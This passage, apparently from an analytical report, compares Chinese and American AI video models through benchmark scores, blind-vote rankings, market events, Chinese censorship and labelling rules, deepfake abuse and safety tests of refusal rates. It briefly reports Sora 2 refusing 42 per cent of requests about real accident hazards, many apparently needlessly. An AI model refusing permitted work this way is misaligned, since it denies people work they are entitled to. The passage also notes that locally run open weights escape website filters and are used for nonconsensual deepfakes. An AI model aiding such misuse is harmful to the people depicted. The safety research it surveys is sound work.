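Zhipu's CogVideoX-5B beat Kling on every criterion, but the printed totals do not match the sums of the four scores. Its lead is 0.57 on the printed totals and 0.36 on the sums. This is probably because Zhipu's raters scored the total from 0 to 5, whereas the four criteria add up to 4 at most. Zhipu also capped the total at 2 for any clip that failed to follow the prompt. Rescaling the sums to five points would give 2.79 for Kling and 3.25 for CogVideoX-5B. The cap could then have lowered both totals, and Kling's by more, because Kling followed prompts less well. Zhipu did not explain the calculation,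 so this is an inference.

A bigger reason for caution is that Zhipu tested its own product with its own prompts and scoring rules. The result is also not direct evidence about Sora, and Kuaishou replaced that version of Kling in September.

### Blind votes in December

Once Sora was released, people could compare it with its competitors without relying on OpenAI's choice of clips. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a website where visitors see two clips made from the same prompt and vote for the better one without knowing which models made them. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. The table below shows the top five on 16 December, a week after Sora's release. The last column gives Sora's expected win rate under the standard Elo formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),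 where d is Sora's lead in points.

| Model | Developer | Rating | Expected share of votes for Sora against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | OpenAI | 1147 | — |
| Kling 1.5 | Kuaishou | 1129 | 53% |
| Hailuo | MiniMax | 1101 | 57% |
| HunyuanVideo | Tencent | 1071 | 61% |
| Mochi 1 | Genmo (US) | 1064 | 62% |

Sora narrowly came first. Voters would have preferred Kling 1.5, which was three months older, in about 47 of 100 pairings with Sora. Three of the top five models were Chinese, including HunyuanVideo, which anyone could download. Neither CogVideoX-5B nor the original Kling made the top five. Vidu was not in the company's chart, so the vote could not settle Shengshu's claim.

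Artificial Analysis had collected more than 200,000 votes on all video models by then, but those on Sora came from a single week. It published the ratings without margins of error. A year later a similar site, LMArena, gave margins of 12 to 17 points either way for its leading models after thousands of votes on each, so an 18-point gap after one week could easily be due to chance. Both the vote and Meta's result put Kling 1.5 close to Sora, but neither shows convincingly which was better.

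### How long the gap was

The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up.

| Event in 2024 | Days after Sora's preview |
|---|---|
| Shengshu previews Vidu, 27 April | 72 |
| Kuaishou unveils Kling and starts an invitation-only test, 6 June | 112 |
| Kuaishou opens Kling worldwide, 24 July | 160 |
| Meta collects the Kling 1.5 clips, 25 September | 223 |
| OpenAI releases Sora, 9 December | 298 |

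The gap between previews was 72 days, or 112 if Vidu is not counted as a match for Sora. Both firms had begun the groundwork well before Sora appeared, so building a rival took longer than either figure. OpenAI had not said how long it had Sora before showing it.

The Chinese models did not lag behind Sora in public access. Kling opened to users worldwide 138 days before Sora did, partly because OpenAI held Sora back while it worked on safeguards. But access means little without quality. Aishi's PixVerse, which made clips only a few seconds long, was available before OpenAI unveiled Sora.

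The lag is longest, and least certain, when measured by quality. If Meta's indirect comparison is right, a Chinese model had roughly matched Sora's published clips by day 223, a little over seven months after the preview. Shengshu had promised in March to match Sora within the year, but Kuaishou came closer to doing so. The version of Sora that people voted on in December was newer and faster, however, and it was still narrowly ahead on day 305.

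A later blind-vote ranking suggests that Chinese models had clearly passed Sora by May 2025, about 15 months after its preview and less than six months after its release. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* lists the original Sora at 1071 points and Kling 2.1 Master at 1168. With that gap, voters would prefer Kling about 64 per cent of the time. Kling 2.1 was available by May 2025.

### The market after 2024

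By then Chinese firms had overtaken the Sora of 2024, but American companies had improved their models too, and OpenAI was no longer the only one to beat. On 12 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) ranked models from Google and OpenAI in the top six places and one from Alibaba seventh. The best Google model led Alibaba's by 93 points, enough to win about 63 per cent of votes between the two.

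Five months later the order had changed. According to Mentat's *China takes the video-model lead*, a second-hand account of the Artificial Analysis ranking in late May 2026, ByteDance's Seedance was first, Kling was just behind, and Chinese labs had seven of the top eight models. Sora and Google's Veo were around eighth and ninth. The two sites draw on different voters and may not have covered the same models, so the rankings don't show exactly when the order changed. But ByteDance had launched Seedance 2.0 in China early that year. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the company soon added it to CapCut for paying users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and several other regions.

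OpenAI was leaving video generation at the same time. It closed the Sora app and website in April, leaving only the API, through which other companies' software could use the model. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the API's closing date.

Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora researchers would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics". Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that OpenAI was putting capital, chips and business products ahead of experiments as Anthropic and Google competed harder. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) relays Wall Street Journal reporting that linked the decision to a possible stock-market listing and a renewed focus on business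 and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that ChatGPT would not get video generation either.

Competition may have contributed to Sora's closure. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, cites industry sources who said that Sora had been lagging behind competing models. Field also says that Sora used a huge amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it. Cost and priorities therefore seem to explain the closure better than defeat by Chinese firms does, especially as Google stayed in the market.

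ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. It generates picture and sound together in clips of up to 30 seconds, which users can extend, while Google's Gemini Omni Flash stops at about 10 seconds (Kobsik, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*, 2026). Users can guide the model with up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips. ByteDance says in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) that it emphasizes such controls because users now expect to finish a whole work with the model, not just generate a clip.

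Kuaishou then fully launched Kling 4.0 on 15 October, according to Eastmoney's *AI影视火爆 可灵Kling 4.0重磅发布* (2026). Like Seedance 2.5, it generates 30-second clips, which users can extend to two minutes. Before extension, both models' clips are still only half as long as the minute of video OpenAI showed in February 2024, and a quarter as long as the two minutes Kuaishou advertised that June. gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026) describes Kling 4.0 as competitive with Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 but not clearly ahead of them.

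Kling had become a sizeable business by then. Caixin Global's *What Are the Realities and Illusions of Domestic AI Video* (2025) reported that it had 22 million registered users and just over 100 million yuan in revenue by February 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it took in 650 million yuan, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to the research firm Sacra. Sacra also estimates that annualised revenue reached US$500 million in March 2026, based on that month's pace. At the pace of the whole quarter, it would be roughly US$370 million a year.

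In July 2026 Kling raised US$2.8 billion in its first funding round separate from Kuaishou, at a valuation of about US$18 billion. The investors included Baidu and two makers of competing models, Alibaba and Tencent. 杨 points out in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* that this valuation exceeded the market value of Kuaishou itself, which still owned most of Kling but had fallen to about US$17 billion by late September. Kling gained some customers when Sora closed, but many creators then made Seedance their first choice, and Kling's annual revenue growth slowed from 300 to 200 per cent in the latest quarter.

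## Political filtering, labelling rules and deepfakes

Critics complained that the Chinese video services blocked political speech and that they did too little to stop deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people or events. Both complaints concern the same checks. A service can examine the prompt before generating anything, the finished clip, or both, and the company running it decides what to look for.

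### What Kling refused

When Kuaishou opened Kling worldwide in July 2024, the American news site TechCrunch tested it with prompts about Chinese politics. Digital Trends' *This new AI video generator just completely outdid Sora* (2024) lists three of them: "Democracy in China", "Chinese President Xi Jinping walking down the street" and one about the Tiananmen Square protests. Each returned a nonspecific error message. Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* attributes the errors to a prompt filter, which rejects requests based on their text.

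The errors gave no reason, so the political explanation is an inference, though a strong one. The prompt about Xi is the weakest evidence, because a service might refuse to depict any living politician, and neither account mentions testing a prompt about another country's leader. That objection doesn't apply to "Democracy in China", which names nobody. TechCrunch ran its test just as Kling dropped its requirement for a Chinese phone number, so people abroad seem to have faced the same restrictions as people in China.

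That month the Financial Times had reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, planned to test whether AI systems "embody core socialist values". According to Digital Watch, companies had to prepare their models to give "safe" answers to thousands of questions.

### The Chinese rules

Kuaishou also had legal duties under the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" covers the use of AI to generate or alter text, sound, images and video. The provisions ban the use of such services to endanger national security, harm the nation's image or produce fake news. Providers must review both what users enter and what the model produces, with software or by hand, and keep a collection of features that identify illegal and "negative" content.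 If they find such content, they must store a record, report it to the authorities and act against the user, for example by closing the account. A prompt filter does part of this and saves computing power, because it stops a request before the model processes it.

The same provisions cover deepfakes. A service that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the people concerned and get their consent. Providers must put a conspicuous label on output that could mislead the public and add a less obtrusive technical mark to everything users make. They must also verify users' identities, for instance through a mobile number, which probably explains why Kling at first asked for a Chinese number.

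China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures ban incitement to subversion or separatism, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the government.

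Labelling rules became more specific on 1 September 2025, when the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect. An AI-generated video must carry a visible notice on its opening screen or around the player, and its metadata must identify the provider and include a reference number for the clip. Platforms where people post videos must check that metadata and label a clip as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform only detects traces of generation. Users can ask for a file without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

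ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* asks whether labelling protects users or just lets platforms avoid responsibility. It notes that the government is tightening controls on misinformation while promoting AI video as a source of economic growth.

None of these rules clearly binds a service that a Chinese company offers only to people abroad. The deep synthesis provisions apply to services within China's territory, according to the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*. The interim measures cover services for the public in mainland China, and the labelling measures take their scope from the earlier rules. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright read the draft labelling rules the same way. The rules do cover foreign services that reach mainland users, and the regulator can have these services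 blocked for violations.

The rules as written probably did not require Kuaishou to refuse a prompt about Tiananmen from someone in Canada. Two possible explanations for the refusal, both guesses, are that a single filter was easier to run and that the company did not want to upset its regulators over clips, wherever they were made.

### Filtered websites and downloadable weights

Users can avoid these checks by downloading a model and running it themselves. The Chinese startup Sand.ai openly released its video model Magi-1 on 21 April 2025 (ComfyUI Wiki, *Sand AI Releases MAGI-1*, 2025). If Sand.ai offers the model to the Chinese public through a website, it must review the prompts and the resulting clips. But someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine without sending Sand.ai anything, so the company cannot refuse their requests. The same is true of the company's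 newer *MAGI-2 Preview*, a 114-billion-parameter model whose weights can also be downloaded.

A downloaded model retains whatever it learned in training. If a developer removed all footage of a protest from the training data, the model might depict that protest badly wherever it ran. But a website's prompt filter does not affect a downloaded copy, so people can use open models to make political satire that a Chinese service would block, and sexual videos of people who never consented.

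### Sexual deepfakes

In *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*, the technology news site 404 Media found that a number of video generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked the most basic safeguards against nonconsensual pornography. People in online communities were already using them to turn a single photograph into a short sexual video. Most of the videos came from mainstream commercial tools. CyberMaterial's summary of the investigation names Aishi's PixVerse and MiniMax's Hailuo among the most widely used. Hany Farid, a synthetic media specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the services needed safeguards, and pointed out that OpenAI's image generator already checked both prompts and finished images.

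Open models spread through the same communities. Alibaba's Wan 2.1 became popular among people who make AI pornography within about 24 hours of its release, and they had shared dozens of clips by then, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. Members of a channel for nonconsensual material welcomed Wan as an improvement on Tencent's HunyuanVideo, which was already popular there.

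*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much of this activity involved each open model. It counted search results for ten popular model families in three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, on the model-sharing site CivitAI and on an archive of CivitAI's material. The table gives each model's percentage share of the general results, then of the sexual results, for three Chinese models and one from the British company Stability AI.

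| Model | Reddit results | Adapted models on CivitAI and the archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8 / 40.1 | 41.2 / 62.0 | 90.6 / 94.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24.0 / 45.5 | 8.8 / 7.8 | — |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 8.7 / 6.0 | 23.7 / 15.9 | 3.3 / 4.9 |
| CogVideoX (Zhipu) | 7.9 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.04 / 0.02 |

Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos on CivitAI and 91 per cent of the others, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. On Reddit it was clearly more prominent in the sexual forums than in the general ones, but so was the British model. Kamachee and colleagues used sexual videos in general, including those of invented people, as a proxy for nonconsensual ones, which are much harder to count.

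Alibaba had reported filtering sexual content from Wan's training data but gave almost no details, and Kamachee and colleagues doubted that the filtering was a strong safeguard. They wrote to all ten developers, including Alibaba, but only CogVideoX's developers replied. Their short message said that they had filtered some sexual material from the training data and evaluated what the model could produce. None of the ten had reported testing whether users could retrain their model to make sexual content.

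Stability AI's image models suggest that thoroughly filtering training data can help. The company removed adult material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and searches on CivitAI for sexual images returned 128 results for the 2.x models, against more than 179,000 for the older 1.x models. Some of that difference has other causes, since users also found version 2.0 poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and may have avoided it for those reasons.

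Keeping weights closed does not guarantee safety either. xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, deliberately allowed sexual content in its closed video generator. In late December 2025, people used its chatbot Grok to alter photographs, producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, many without the consent of the people shown.

Caixin Global (2026) calls the Chinese platforms Kuaishou, Bilibili and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) a "dumping ground" for illegal AI-generated content. Douyin removed more than 380,000 videos in 2025 for breaking its rules on obscenity and pornography.

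### Tests of what the models refuse

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, July 2024) is an early safety test for video models. It has 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, including pornography, violence, public figures and misinformation. More than half of the prompts came from real users of video generators. The team ran the prompts through two American services, Pika and Runway's Gen-2, and two open models, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora. GPT-4 judged one frame from each second of video, and 60 volunteers also rated the clips, with at least three people rating each one.

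By the volunteers' ratings, the average share of unsafe videos across the categories was 41 per cent for Gen-2, 47 for Stable Video Diffusion, 52 for Open-Sora and 59 for Pika. For public figures, the rates for all four were between 83 and 100 per cent. Pika's rate on politically sensitive prompts was only 14 per cent, which Miao and colleagues attribute to a filter that recognised political keywords. An American service therefore filtered political prompts too, although the category included hate symbols and insulting depictions of politicians as well as sensitive historical events. Open-Sora's rate in this category was 25 per cent, partly because the model was not good enough to depict what the prompts asked for, so a low rate can't be taken as evidence of safeguards.

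*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, measured refusals separately from harmful output. It used 780 prompts in 13 risk categories. Some were openly harmful, while others appeared harmless but had a harmful purpose. GPT-4o judged each clip from ten frames, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 86 per cent of the time.

| Model | Access | Requests refused | Requests that produced harmful video |
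|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | open weights | 0% | 36% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | open weights | 0% | 33% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | open weights | 0% | 33% |
| VideoCrafter2 | open weights | 0% | 24% |
| Pika | closed | 3% | 40% |
| Luma | closed | 25% | 17% |
| Nova Reel (Amazon) | closed | 63% | 10% |

None of the open models tested, including Zhipu's CogVideoX-5B, refused any prompts. Pika, a closed American service, produced harmful video more often than CogVideoX did. The clearest difference was in refusals, which separated open models from closed services rather than Chinese developers from American ones. Amazon's model did best, but two of the researchers worked at Amazon, which is a reason for others to repeat the test.

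Neither benchmark included Kling, Hailuo or Vidu. The closest thing to a direct comparison is an informal test by TIME, whose journalists tried prompts they had used on Google's video model on ByteDance's Seedance, through Dreamina. Seedance rejected many of them for breaking its community guidelines, but it still produced a realistic clip of American soldiers delivering aid to Palestinian refugees, which someone could have passed off as news. TIME gave no refusal rate for either model, and ByteDance did not respond to its request for comment.

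American services also differ widely in how often they refuse requests. *ICAT* (2026), a study of whether video models can predict physical accidents, counted refusals by two of them. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 5,266 of 12,538 requests, or 42.0 per cent, while Google's Veo 3.1 refused 156 of 7,428, or 2.1 per cent. Both returned exactly 7,272 videos, so the researchers probably resubmitted some refused requests, which would raise Sora's figure. The requests concerned hazards documented in real incidents, so many of Sora's refusals may have been unnecessary. The three open models in the study ran locally and had no means of refusing.

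A service that refuses most prompts on one subject may still produce other kinds of harmful video. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, an analysis for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16 of them. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 prompts on four generators, including Sora and Veo. The generators produced antisemitic or extremist video in at least 40 per cent of the tests, according to Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*.

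### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI had held Sora back to work on misinformation, hateful content, bias and labelling. Even in December, it let only a few testers upload pictures of people, to guard against deepfakes.

By then, anyone who wanted to make a misleading clip could use Kling or PixVerse, so keeping Sora closed prevented less harm than it would have in February.

Kamachee and colleagues reject a similar "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument about open models. They argue that safeguards still matter when an unsafe alternative exists, because many people will not bother to find it. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors, who are more likely to be put off by small obstacles.

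This supports releasing a model with safeguards more than delaying its release. Safeguards reduce misuse for as long as they stay in place, while a delay only postpones misuse unless the developer uses the time to build safeguards. OpenAI spent some of its ten-month delay on safeguards and some on a faster model, but has not said how much time each took. The Chinese releases therefore weakened the case for keeping Sora closed, especially once Kling was available abroad, but not the case for restricting what people could do with it.

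### Film characters and actors

China's interim measures require services to respect intellectual property and people's rights over their own image. Hollywood studios have accused two Chinese firms of ignoring such rights. In 2025 Disney, Warner Bros. and others sued one of them, MiniMax, in the United States, alleging "massive" copyright infringement. The case moved slowly because the three companies named as defendants are in China and Singapore. Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in late December the studios were still trying to deliver the complaint and had asked the judge not to dismiss the case over the delay.

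The dispute with ByteDance began when the company launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Users filled social media with clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026), and a fake fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise went viral. Disney and Paramount demanded that ByteDance stop. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

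ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards, but Linington, in *Hollywood declares war on ByteDance* (2026), found that it had given no details or dates. In March the company reportedly paused the model's worldwide release (AInauten, *ByteDance has reportedly suspended the global rollout of its new AI video*, 2026, citing The Information).

The most detailed account of what followed comes from Atlas Cloud (2026), an AI vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. It reports that two American senators called on ByteDance to shut Seedance down, but that the company relaunched it with watermarks and filters for real faces and protected characters. American users got access on 7 April. No studio had sued over Seedance 2.0 by 16 July, two weeks before ByteDance released its successor.
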